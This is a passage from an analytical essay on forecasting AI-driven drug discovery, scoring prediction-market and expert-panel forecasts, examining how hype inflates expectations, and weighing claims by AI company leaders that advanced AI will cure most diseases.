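The last assumption is the most generous, because trials and review cost about $434 million per approved drug, including failures. If the company paid this itself, each $1 billion drug would contribute only $566 million, and the company would need 15 approvals. If it didn't pay these costs and the approvals came after seven years instead of ten, the number needed would fall from 8.5 to 6.2, because investors would wait less time for their return.

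Investors could justify the price of Exscientia's shares by believing that it would probably win eight or nine approvals, or that it had a one-in-ten chance of winning 85. Some may have bought the shares because they hoped AI would transform the whole industry. A later fall in value therefore doesn't prove that the original price was unreasonable.

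## What prediction markets, expert panels and sceptics expected

Companies that sell AI drug discovery gain from optimistic forecasts. Traders on prediction markets and members of expert panels usually have less to gain from optimism, so their forecasts might be more accurate. They also give probabilities, which makes it possible to calculate Brier scores.

### An approval by the end of 2025

On Manifold, people bet play money on user-written questions, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* would resolve Yes if "non-human agents" had done a significant part of the design of a newly approved drug. Repurposed drugs did not count, which ruled out baricitinib.

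The price was 30% in January 2025, 14% in July and 9% in mid-December. No drug met the condition, since Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) was still reporting in July 2026 that AI had yet to discover a drug with FDA approval. The correct answer was therefore No, and the three prices score as follows:

- January: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.090
- July: (0.14 − 0)² = 0.020
- December: (0.09 − 0)² = 0.008

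All three scores are much better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. But the question was easy. An average FDA review takes 16 months, so a company hoping for approval by the end of 2025 needed to apply by about August 2024. In January 2025 zasocitinib, the nearest candidate, was still in Phase III. A forecast of 2% would have been more sensible than 30%, and would have scored 0.0004.

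The falling price doesn't show that traders were learning much either. If 30% was right in January and approval was equally likely in every month of the year, the remaining chance would have fallen to about 15% by mid-July and about 1.5% by mid-December just because time had passed. The July price was close to 15%, but the December price was six times too high.

One reason is that hardly anyone was trading. By January, Manifold had recorded 28 traders and 684 mana of bets on the question, less than the 1,000 mana it offered new users for joining. Someone who bet on No at that price and waited a year would have made a 43% profit, but only in play money.

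### A drug through Phase I

A second market was too pessimistic, at least according to its official result. Traders on Manifold's *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system pass…* bet on whether such a drug would pass Phase I by the end of 2025. "AlphaFold-like" included any deep-learning system that designs new proteins with comparable accuracy. The market's probability stayed around 20% from January to July and had reached 68% by 14 December. The market resolved to Yes the next day because of GB-0895, the asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines.

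The company had reported good Phase I results and was about to start Phase III. But the market's rules required the last day of the Phase I trial to fall in 2025, and one trader pointed out that the trial would not formally end until May 2027. The user who resolved the market admitted that the drug had not technically passed Phase I, but judged that it had met the criterion "by at least 90%". Two AI chatbots that the user consulted favoured Yes, and a trader who lost mana agreed with the decision.

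The table gives Brier scores for both markets. The last column shows what the Phase I forecasts would have scored if the user had applied the end-date rule strictly.

| Date in 2025 | Approval market | Score | Phase I market | Score with Yes | Score with No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 0.090 | 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| July | 14% | 0.020 | 19% | 0.656 | 0.036 |
| Mid-December | 9% | 0.008 | 68% | 0.102 | 0.462 |

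The scores depend on one disputed date. With the official result, the two January prices have an average Brier score of 0.365, which is worse than answering 50% to both questions. With the strict reading, they average 0.065, which is very good. A sceptic who gave both events no chance would average 0.5 with the official result and a perfect zero with the strict reading.

### The share of drug sales

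The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more careful attempt to find out what informed people expect. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, runs the panel and offers prizes for accuracy. In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered its questions about AI and science, along with 58 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 1,022 members of the public.

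One question was what "percent of sales of recently approved U.S. drugs" would come from "AI-discovered drugs and products derived from AI-discovered drugs" in 2027, 2030 and 2040. "Recently approved" covers drugs the FDA approved in the year in question or the year before. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert expected 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. The other two groups gave similar answers for the first two dates but differed widely on 2040:

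| Group | Median for 2040 | Lowest quarter of the group | Highest quarter of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25% | 10% or less | 50% or more |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 15% or less | 70% or more |
| Public | 15% | 7% or less | 30% or more |

Superforecasters usually expect less from AI than experts do when the two groups disagree, so their optimism here is unusual. It may have more to do with which drugs would count as AI-discovered than with expected progress in medicine. Many of the panellists who gave high figures argued that AI would be a standard tool by 2040, so most new drugs would qualify. If so, the share could reach 45% without patients getting any more drugs than they would have anyway. Others thought one or two best-selling drugs could account for a large part of the total.

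Read literally, the panel's definition would make the right answer for 2030 close to zero. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts a drug only if its discovery relied on steps that "would likely not have occurred without post-2022 AI capabilities". That reading excludes rentosertib, which Insilico had named as its candidate by February 2021, and zasocitinib, which Nimbus designed before 2022. On the averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, a drug that entered preclinical studies in January 2023 would win approval in October 2032. The figures in the panel's background notes imply an even later date, with an average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval alone.

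Yet the same notes cited Boston Consulting Group's count of AI-discovered molecules, most of which date from before 2023. One expert took this as a sign that the organisers meant the term broadly. The institute's staff will settle the matter by checking how each company describes its drug's discovery, and will ask at least five outside specialists if unsure.

Their decision about zasocitinib could determine the result for 2027. The average sales figures for new drugs that the organisers gave the panel imply that all the drugs approved in 2026 and 2027 would earn roughly $23 billion in 2027, so the experts' 1.6% would be about $370 million. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, the drug would have to sell about twice as well as the average new drug to reach that amount on its own by the end of the year.

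The Brier score doesn't work for these forecasts because the answer is a percentage, not a yes or no. Panellists gave a median, a figure they thought the result had a 25% chance of falling below, and a figure they thought it had a 75% chance of falling below. LEAP's scoring rule penalises a median by its distance from the result. It penalises the 25% figure three times as heavily for being too high as for being too low by the same amount, and the reverse is true for the 75% figure. This rewards people for reporting their real uncertainty. The first scores can't be calculated until the 2027 sales figures are available.

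### Filings, approvals and cures

Questions with closer deadlines would build up a record sooner. In Good Judgment Open's *Between 9 February 2026 and 29 May 2026, how many…* (2026), the drug company Roche asked how many of four companies (Absci, Insilico, Isomorphic Labs and Recursion) would announce a first application to test a new drug in people, in the US, China, Hong Kong or Australia. On the opening day, forecasters gave a 35% chance that none would, 50% for one company, 12% for two and 3% for three. That is a 65% chance of at least one, which would score 0.12 if any of them announced an application in time and 0.42 if none did. The outcome is unconfirmed, so the forecast can't yet be scored.

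Traders in Manifold's longer-term markets have been less careful. Seven had bet on *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA…*, which covers approvals up to the end of 2030 and requires AI to have helped generate the molecule. They gave a 21% chance of none, 47% for one to five, and 5% for more than 100. The last figure makes little sense, because only 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials by December 2025, and at the usual success rates regulators would eventually approve between eight and 16 of them. The market's expected total was still 16 by 2030, and more than half of that came from the small chance of over 50 approvals.

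Manifold's *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure…* put the chance of such a cure before 2030 at 55%, which looks too high even though the market had 113 traders. To count, the treatment must cure more than half of patients with a disease that affects at least a million people and had no previous cure. A drug approved in December 2029 would typically have entered Phase I in October 2022, based on averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, or in mid-2019, based on the 10.5-year average in LEAP's notes. Some traders had raised the problem of timing in the comments, and one called the price "way too high" because the molecule would have to exist already.

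The nearest question on Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, is *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?* (2020), which is not about AI. The median of 19 forecasters was about 69, nearly 40% more than the current 50 or so a year, and they gave even odds that the number would be between 42 and 116. If the median proves right, AI might be part of the reason, but the question would not show how much it contributed.

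Some platforms don't score their questions on this subject. In *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application…*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether, by the end of 2035, the agency would let a company begin human trials using only computer simulations as preclinical evidence. The platform stopped taking forecasts in February 2025 and marked the question as unscored.

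### The sceptics' record

Sceptics are harder to score than the crowd. In their best-known arguments, Derek Lowe, Andreas Bender and Jack Scannell say AI might disappoint because of messy data, the choice of compound and weak laboratory tests. They give no date or probability, so their arguments can't turn out false in the way that Gartner's forecast for 2025 did. Nor can Santoro's argument on ProMarket that all of AI's gain so far has come in the cheap early stages, because it describes results that are already known.

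People could turn these arguments into forecasts. For example, if laboratory tests are the main obstacle, AI-discovered drugs should keep failing in Phase II about as often as other drugs until the tests improve. The ten Phase II results counted so far are too few to check this prediction.

Less prominent sceptics have been more specific. One LEAP panellist wrote in 2025 that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase III, so 2027 was "likely too soon for many, if any" approvals. Zasocitinib was already in Phase III, but the claim was reasonable under a strict definition of "AI-discovered". If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, the panellist will still be right that 2027 was too soon for many approvals, but whether it was too soon for any will depend on whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered.

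Sceptics have been too pessimistic as well. The clearest case is the traders who held the Phase I market near 20%, if the official result stands. One user posted the chatbot GPT-5 Pro's estimate of only 8%, an estimate that scores 0.85. Another sceptical trader wrongly guessed, in an early comment on the approval market copied in Manifold, that researchers would claim the credit even for a drug that an algorithm had designed on its own. Companies have more often overstated AI's role.

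### Who forecasts better?

The best case for outsiders comes from comparing two forecasts of AI's share of new drugs. In 2023 Gartner forecast more than 30% by 2025, while the median LEAP expert forecast 1.6% for 2027. The panel's figure is far more plausible. But the comparison is not a fair test, because the panellists had two more years of evidence and the two forecasts measure different things.

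Telling which forecaster is better would also take many questions. Suppose that an event happens 10% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 30%. The second forecaster's Brier score will be worse by 0.04 on average, but on any one question it will be 0.08 worse if the event doesn't happen and 0.32 better if it does. It takes about 35 unrelated questions before luck becomes an unlikely explanation for an average gap of 0.04. The two Manifold markets that can be scored are far too few, even without the dispute over one of them.

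Larger tests exist for related subjects. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions about AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, which 169 people answered in 2022. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress.

Forecasters overestimated how much AI chatbots would help novices with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and some with AI chatbots as well. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with chatbots to complete all three tasks, and the median virologist expected 40%. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those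 without chatbots, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters came closer than experts, and virologists did particularly badly although they knew the work best.

Forecasts for drug discovery could be too high or too low, because progress depends both on how good AI becomes and on how much it helps with physical experiments. Within LEAP, members of the public with poor forecasting records expected somewhat faster progress in drug discovery than those with good ones, but Murphy and colleagues found that the link was weak. The superforecasters, who have the best records, expected the most for 2040. Their past accuracy is a reason to take their 45% forecast seriously, but it was mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved much sooner.

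## How hype distorts forecasts

Hype is publicity that overstates the evidence. It can distort a forecast even when nobody lies, because most people who forecast what AI will do for medicine rely on company announcements, and companies share good news more eagerly than bad.

### Early results mistaken for benefits

A company can count molecules, months saved and drugs in trials long before it knows whether any patient gets better. Investors want news sooner than that, so the company reports these figures. People take them as a sign that medicines are on the way, and expect more medicines than are likely to succeed in trials.

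Around the end of 2022, Recursion's Chris Gibson appeared on a podcast made by Baillie Gifford, an investment firm that had backed Recursion since 2019. The company had five drugs in human trials, far more than most companies of its size and age. Gibson concluded that "the hypothesis that we can leverage technology to scale drug discovery is working".

In a narrow sense it was, since Recursion had got many drugs into trials. But if all five were entering Phase I, the chance that at least one would win approval was 29% at the usual success rate of 6.7% (1 − 0.933⁵), or 53% at a success rate of 14%. Gibson singled out the programme for cerebral cavernous malformations as one of the most advanced, but Recursion dropped the drug, REC-994, in 2025.

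The US National Institutes of Health, which had given Recursion an early grant, published a "success story" reporting that the company has two drugs in Phase I, one of them for the same blood vessel disease (NIH, 2024). Reaching Phase I may be a fair definition of success for a grant meant to help small companies grow, but it means little for patients. *Predictive, Not Prescriptive*, an essay on AI in drug research, points out that thousands of conventional drugs have reached Phase I and then failed.

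Claims about speed cause the same error. Raminderpal Singh, who advises companies on AI, criticises those who promise "10x faster drug development" for confusing the early stages with the whole process. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, told Scientific Computing World that AI might in some cases cut development from ten years to nine (*Why the AI drug revolution hasn’t delivered*).

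### Loud starts and quiet endings

When a trial begins, the company issues a press release, and its partners and the trade press repeat it. When a drug is dropped, the company has little reason to publicize it. People who follow the field through the news therefore hear about nearly all the trials that start but only some of the drugs that are dropped. Suppose a company starts trials of ten drugs and abandons six, but a reader hears about only two of the six. The reader will think eight drugs are still in development when only four are, and will expect about twice as many approvals as they should.

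Companies can also present the end of a programme alongside better news. In May 2025, Endpoints News reported the cuts that ended REC-994 under the headline *Recursion cuts nearly half of its pipeline, including its most advanced program*. GeneOnline, by contrast, credits Recursion with reducing its cash burn by roughly 35% since the end of 2024 "without compromising programs or milestones". That phrase may refer only to the programmes Recursion kept, but someone who read only the GeneOnline article would be unlikely to guess that the company had dropped so many others.

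### A label that changes with the result

Because nobody has set a standard for "AI-discovered", people can decide whether a drug qualifies after they know how it did. If they use a broad definition for successes and a strict one for failures, the success rate will look too high.

Schrödinger's physics-based simulations helped produce both zasocitinib and SGR-2921. After zasocitinib succeeded in Phase III, parts of the trade press called it an AI drug. By the same definition, SGR-2921, which Schrödinger abandoned after two patients died, is an AI failure. Counting only zasocitinib raises the success rate for these two drugs from 50% to 100%.

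Journalists can mention AI when a drug looks promising and leave it out when a drug fails without being dishonest. AI makes a good story when they are looking for what is new about a promising pill, but when they report two deaths, the deaths matter more than how chemists designed the molecule. Singh expects good Phase III results to support "physics-enabled AI design", which is reasonable as long as bad results for drugs designed in the same way count against it.

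Sceptics can instead define "AI-discovered" narrowly. Scientific Computing World states that no AI-discovered drug has reached patients, which is true only if baricitinib does not count as one.

### New targets for old ones

A company that is going to miss a target can set a new one with a later date. The new target gets the attention because it concerns the future, and few people go back to check the old one. If the company keeps doing this, it is always too early to check its latest forecasts, and people don't learn how far to trust them.

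Counting from its founding, Recursion's 100 drugs were due by November 2023. About a year before that date, Gibson instead talked on the Baillie Gifford podcast about doubling the industry's success rate over the next decade. In January 2024, two months after the deadline, Gibson was predicting cheaper medicines. According to GEN, Gibson hoped to see the savings in 5 to 10 years and otherwise expected them in 10 to 15, which means the forecast can't fail until 15 years have passed.

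Changing a target is sensible when the evidence changes, and Gibson explained some of what had changed. The patent system and other incentives had made it hard to repurpose abandoned drugs at scale. Recursion had also expected big drug companies to adopt its methods quickly, and when they did not, it had to run its own trials. These reasons would help anyone forecasting the company's progress. But when asked how the original vision had changed, Gibson did not mention the 100 drugs.

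### Why the boldest forecasts are heard most

Even if forecasters are right on average, the public can get the wrong impression. Suppose ten people forecast how many drugs AI will produce by a certain date, the correct answer is 10, and each guess is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. If journalists quote only the highest guess, the public will hear a figure of about 18 on average (20 × 10/11), although none of the ten exaggerated.

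Founders' forecasts skew optimistic because people who expect AI to do little for medicine don't start AI drug companies. Those who do usually have a reason to think the normal odds don't apply to them. In 2019, Recursion's co-founder Chris Gibson told Business Insider that more than 90% of AI drug start-ups worked on only one part of the problem and would struggle to change the industry that way, while Recursion was doing something broader.

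In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, describes "uniqueness bias", the tendency to see one's own project as more exceptional than it is. Managers who think their project has no equal see nothing to learn from earlier ones. Flyvbjerg cites research on IT projects in which managers who thought their project was unique performed significantly worse than others.

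Investors can make the same mistake. In the podcast, Baillie Gifford's Tom Slater said that investors usually value a drug company by estimating each drug's sales, adjusting for its odds of success and adding up the results. Slater thought Recursion's value lay instead in its technology, because it could keep producing drugs. But that technology is worth only what its drugs eventually earn, so leaving out their odds of success makes it look more valuable than it is.

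Large promises also attract funding. Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin examined an earlier wave of enthusiasm in *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2004), comparing spending on biotechnology research with several measures of output. They found that output had not kept up with spending and that biotechnology was spreading slowly and in small steps, as earlier technologies had. According to BioEdge's *Is the biotech revolution a myth?*, they argued that innovators needed "to create high expectations to get access to the very considerable resources" that medical research requires.

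One backer's confidence can then persuade the next. In an earlier version of its success story, NIH (2021) quotes Gibson as saying that the agency's support "gave a lot of investors confidence". Their money made Recursion look more credible, but none of this showed whether its drugs worked.

The press favours numbers that are easy to remember. Levine introduced an interview with Gibson by mentioning the 100 drugs, and years later Fierce Biotech's *After a decade of hype, Najat Khan is bringing Recursion back down* still described Gibson as known for promising them. A founder who forecast one or two drugs, probably after 2030, would have got much less attention.

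Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied how such hopes rise and fall. They interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans, including scientists, surgeons, regulators and patient groups. In the early 1990s, researchers had learned to add human genes to animal tissue to prevent the most immediate form of rejection. Many thought the rest would be easy, and one British company expected to begin human trials in 1996. But the immune system had other defences, and ten years later the interviewees thought their early hopes had been naive.

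Some of them had already moved those hopes to stem cells. A kidney surgeon who admitted misjudging animal organs saw no reason to expect stem cells to be as difficult. A biotechnology researcher predicted that stem cells would run into the same problems, and blamed the pressure to raise money.

Brown and Michael suggest that the people closest to the experiments are often less certain than those who use or fund the results, though their study was too small to show how common this is. A scientist who founds a company belongs to both groups, and may be cautious in the laboratory but confident with investors. Founders can also profit from a rising share price years before anybody knows whether the technology works, while investors and patients suffer most if it fails.

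### Honest optimism and deliberate overstatement

People underestimate how long things will take even when they have nothing to sell. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students expected to need another 34 days, but those who finished during the study took 55. The researchers also asked when the students would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by that date.

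This habit of planning for a smooth run is called the planning fallacy. The students knew their earlier work had often been late, but they thought about how they would finish this project rather than how previous ones had gone. In a later experiment, the researchers told some students to connect their past experience to the new prediction, and the bias disappeared in that group.

Flyvbjerg argues that people also exaggerate deliberately to get large projects approved. In 2003, he debated this with Daniel Kahneman, one of the two psychologists who named the planning fallacy. They eventually agreed that both explanations were right, and that deliberate exaggeration matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise.

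Few people admit in public that early budgets are set low to win approval. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, did so when writing about a transport terminal that had gone about $300 million over budget. He called the first budget for such projects "really just a down payment" and argued that nobody would approve them if they knew the real cost. Flyvbjerg quotes him in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014).

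Either cause leads to what Flyvbjerg calls "survival of the unfittest". Suppose two companies have equally good software, but one forecasts ten drugs and the other forecasts two. An investor who believes both will fund the first, even though its forecast is worse, and the more honest company learns to promise more next time.

A wrong forecast is not evidence of dishonesty, though. Outsiders often can't tell whether a forecaster was exaggerating or sincerely too hopeful, and people can come to believe whatever helps them. Starting from the base rate for similar finished projects corrects for both. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) calls this reference class forecasting.

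### When a goal becomes a forecast

Gibson defended very ambitious targets in Bio-IT World's *How Recursion Hopes to Harness the Big Picture View* (2023), arguing that people with easy goals use the tools they already have, and that only goals that are very hard, "if not seemingly impossible", force them to find new ones. The argument has some merit, since a company that wanted two drugs would have had little reason to build a laboratory where robots can run 2.2 million experiments a week.

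Ambitious goals also attract people and money. Recursion once released a large set of its data and invited outsiders to analyse it. More than 860 teams took part, and the company hired one of the two highest-ranked contestants. Many of the data scientists who competed had not studied biology since school, so the competition may have drawn people into drug discovery who would otherwise have worked on something else.

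The economist Albert Hirschman made a more general case for overoptimism in 1967. He thought people underestimate both how hard a project will be and how inventive they will become once they are stuck with it. If they had known the difficulties in advance, he argued, they would never have begun, and the world would have lost something valuable.

Hirschman had studied only 11 projects. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) tested the idea on 2,062 large infrastructure projects in 104 countries. On average, railways cost 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers. Among the 327 projects with figures for both costs and benefits, unexpectedly high benefits outweighed the extra costs in only 22%.

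Hirschman's argument may work better for drugs than for railways. A railway rarely earns many times what its planners expected, whereas one very successful drug can pay for dozens of failures. A drug project can therefore be a good investment even if it will probably fail. But that is a reason to tell investors the odds, because they can choose to back such a project knowing the risk.

The 100 drugs may have been a goal rather than a forecast. Levine called them a goal, Fortune called them a prediction and Fierce Biotech called them a promise. Levine's description best fits Gibson's defence of "seemingly impossible" goals, since a person who describes a goal that way presumably doesn't expect to reach it.

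The most useful way to tell a goal from a forecast is to ask what the speaker wants the listener to do. A number that a chief executive uses to motivate staff can remain a goal. The same number becomes a forecast when it is used to persuade people to buy shares or join a trial, because they need to know how likely it is. Recursion's failure to produce 100 drugs counts against that number as a forecast, but it may still have been useful to staff as a goal.

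The American Moon programme combined an ambitious goal with a cautious forecast. NASA's engineers first estimated that it would cost $10 billion. The agency's leaders objected that the engineers had assumed everything would work, and the engineers raised their estimate to $13 billion. The leaders then asked Congress for $20 billion, and the programme came in on budget, as Flyvbjerg recounts. A drug company could set its scientists a goal of 100 drugs while telling its investors to expect two.

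### Giving up on a field too early

Disappointment can also distort forecasts. In their last experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when someone else would finish a task. These observers paid more attention to the other person's past record, but they overestimated how long the task would take.

Some verdicts on biotechnology were premature. *Disappointing biotech* (2005) assessed 61 biotech medicines that Europe had approved between 1995 and 2003. The researchers considered only a quarter of them a real advance, according to PharmaTimes' *Biotech “has not delivered,” claims study* (2005). But in a Cambridge Judge Business School study of 19 years of FDA approvals, biotech companies accounted for 138 of the 237 drugs that received priority review, which is for significant improvements in treating serious conditions.

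The two results are not directly comparable, because biotech companies also develop ordinary pills. *The rise (and decline?) of biotechnology* reports that established drug companies still won more approvals overall. Nightingale and Martin were probably right that biotechnology would change medicine slowly, but anyone who took this to mean it would never matter was wrong.

Other fields recovered from worse reputations. A press report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society called gene therapy "an expensive myth", but in 2017 the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease. Transplanting animal organs into people had seemed hopeless to many of the people Brown and Michael interviewed, but in 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient.

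People may be making this mistake about AI now. Singh quotes a chief executive who complained that AI drug discovery had brought "failure after failure" for a decade. Suppose somebody thinks AI is equally likely to have doubled the approval rate, from 6.7% to 13.4%, or left it unchanged, and then sees ten AI-discovered drugs fail in a row. That would happen 50% of the time if AI made no difference and 24% of the time if it had doubled the rate, so the person should lower their estimate of the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 32%. Ten failures are a reason for doubt, but far from proof that AI doesn't help.

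In Scientific Computing World, Rachel DeVay Jacobson, co-founder of Powerhouse Biology, judges speed, safety and effectiveness separately. This approach is more useful because people can welcome a faster project without expecting the drug to work, and they know which result would be a reason to change their minds.

### How to check an announcement

A reader can correct for much of this by asking a few questions about each announcement:

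- Which stage has the drug passed? Base rates give a starting estimate for the rest. A drug that has just entered Phase II, for example, has about a 14% chance of approval (0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918).
- Did AI find the target, the molecule or a new use? It helps to decide whether the drug counts as AI-discovered before its results arrive, and to keep to that decision if it fails.
- When did the clock start and stop? A claim about speed also needs a fair comparison, such as recent projects with similar targets.
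- Which drugs are missing? An archived copy of the company's website from two or three years ago will often list some that have since disappeared. The trial registry may show what happened to them.
- Did the company choose its main measure of success before the trial began? Gibson told GEN that the REC-994 trial measured "lots of different potential efficacy endpoints" to find one for a larger study. That is reasonable in an early trial. But if a company tests a useless drug on 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.
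- How much money has changed hands? In a partnership, the upfront payment is a better guide to the buyer's confidence than the headline total.
- What did the same person or company predict for today? If an old target has disappeared, the new one deserves less trust unless somebody has explained why.
- Who gains if people believe the forecast, and who pays if it is wrong?

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein recommend rewarding forecasters who turn out to be right and penalising those who are wrong. Readers can test their own forecasts in a similar way. When they first see an announcement, they can write down how likely they think the predicted result is and when they expect it, then check both against what happens.

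## Judging claims that advanced AI will cure disease

The most ambitious forecasts about AI and medicine now come from people who run AI companies. They predict an end to most diseases, far beyond the 100 drugs that Recursion once promised. They are assuming much more capable AI than the software behind the drugs now in trials, so the failure of earlier forecasts doesn't automatically count against theirs.

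### What the claims say

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and has worked as a biologist. The five to ten years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, which he describes as something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or much later, and warned that the whole forecast could easily be wrong.

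The results Amodei predicted include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers, according to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to his essay. If powerful AI came early, he expected all of these results seven to twelve years after the essay, between late 2031 and late 2036.

Amodei wrote in August 2026 that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years (The News International, *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases*, 2026). Mion reported the same forecast in September (*Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). Ramesh added in November that some leaders question whether the forecast is realistic (*Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, 2026).

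The deadline falls between August 2031 and August 2036 when counted from August 2026, which almost exactly matches the essay's early case, so Amodei has not pushed the date back. But the headlines give the deadline in years from today and omit the condition that powerful AI must arrive first. "Could help cure" is also easy to satisfy, because even drafting the paperwork for a trial would count as help.

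Scoring the essay's forecast requires a measure of progress, such as the number of drugs approved. At the current 50 or so new drugs a year, 50 to 100 years of progress would mean 2,500 to 5,000 drugs, and fitting them into five to ten years would take about 500 a year. At the usual success rates and trial sizes, with one trial per phase, that would require about 1.8 million trial participants a year instead of 180,000. Amodei expects better drugs, which would need fewer attempts, so the number of participants could be much lower. One general method, such as a safe way to edit genes in any organ, might also treat many diseases.

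Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and runs its sister company Isomorphic Labs, was more tentative than most headlines suggest. In April 2025, he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025) quotes him more fully as saying "one day maybe we can cure all diseases" and "Maybe within the next decade or so".

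Later coverage soon dropped most of the doubts. The headline of Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) expressed doubt only through the word "could". In June 2026, the description of an interview by Nickson (2026), *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)*, stated that Hassabis believes AI "will help cure every disease on Earth within a decade". Counting the decade from 2026 instead of 2025 also moved the deadline from 2035 to 2036.

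On *60 Minutes*, Hassabis contrasted the ten years it takes to "design just one drug" with the months or weeks AI might need. But most of that time is spent testing the drug, not designing it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis later said moving discovery from the laboratory to the computer could make it "1,000 times more efficient". Even if discovery became 1,000 times as fast, the trials would take just as long.

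In October 2026, Hassabis expected AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind within two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). If it arrived in October 2028 and produced a perfect drug candidate the same day, the FDA would, at the average pace, approve that drug in July 2038, at least two years after either deadline. Dubach quotes Hassabis as saying that solving drug design will take "half a dozen more breakthroughs" as large as AlphaFold.

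OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has mused that people might one day simply ask ChatGPT to cure cancer, according to The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026). The claim has no deadline, so it can't turn out false.

OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) is more cautious than its title. It gives no date for any cure and acknowledges that human trials are the main bottleneck. It reports that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, three-quarters of them to find and compare research papers. These figures don't show whether anyone's health improved. The paper also gives the example of Valius, a company that found possible treatments for all 15 tumours it analysed, but doesn't report how those patients fared.

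The paper also credits Exscientia with the first AI-designed molecule "to enter human clinical trials in under 12 months". That molecule was DSP-1181, and the 12 months covered only its early research.

OpenAI asks governments to make medical data easier to use, give researchers sustained access to advanced AI, and expand the capacity for laboratory tests and human trials. OpenAI sells access to advanced AI, so it could profit from the second request. The third request, for more testing capacity, deals with the obstacle that most earlier forecasters overlooked.

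### Isomorphic's first human trial

The dates Isomorphic set for its first human trials offer an earlier test of these hopes. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year, according to Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year*. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was preparing for trials, but none began that year. Hassabis then moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

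In April 2026, Mugglehead reported that Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, had told an audience in London that human studies were coming soon but had given no firm date. In October, 澎湃新闻 still reported that the company planned to apply for and begin its first trial by the end of the year. On 17 November, Hassabis declined to give an updated target. He said the company was on track with its submissions to regulators and would have more to announce in 2027, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026).

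That day, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that positive preclinical results were "setting the stage for clinical entry". It did not name its first candidate or give a date for the first dose, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) pointed out. Isomorphic therefore missed its first date and will very probably miss its second.

Its software improved a great deal during the delay. In February 2026, the company reported that its drug design engine had correctly predicted how a small molecule sits in its target in about half of the hardest test cases, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. AlphaFold 3 did so in about a quarter. But a company must still make the molecules and test them for safety before giving them to people, a step Jaderberg called "humbling", Fortune (2026) reported.

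Recursion, using much older AI, got permission for its first trial less than five years after its founding. Isomorphic, founded in 2021, has already taken about as long. The comparison is a little unfair to Isomorphic because Recursion began with existing compounds.

Investors still gave Isomorphic $5 billion in November, and Hassabis described the aim as "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year", according to Dina. If that means choosing 200 candidates a year, about nine a year would be approved at the usual success rate. If it means 200 approvals a year, Isomorphic alone would produce four times as many new drugs as the whole industry does now.

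### How advanced AI could break with the record

Amodei mainly argues that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist", not just the tool for analysing data that people picture. It would design experiments, direct robots or people to run them, and invent new methods. If he is right, the results of drugs designed with narrower software are weak evidence of what powerful AI could do.

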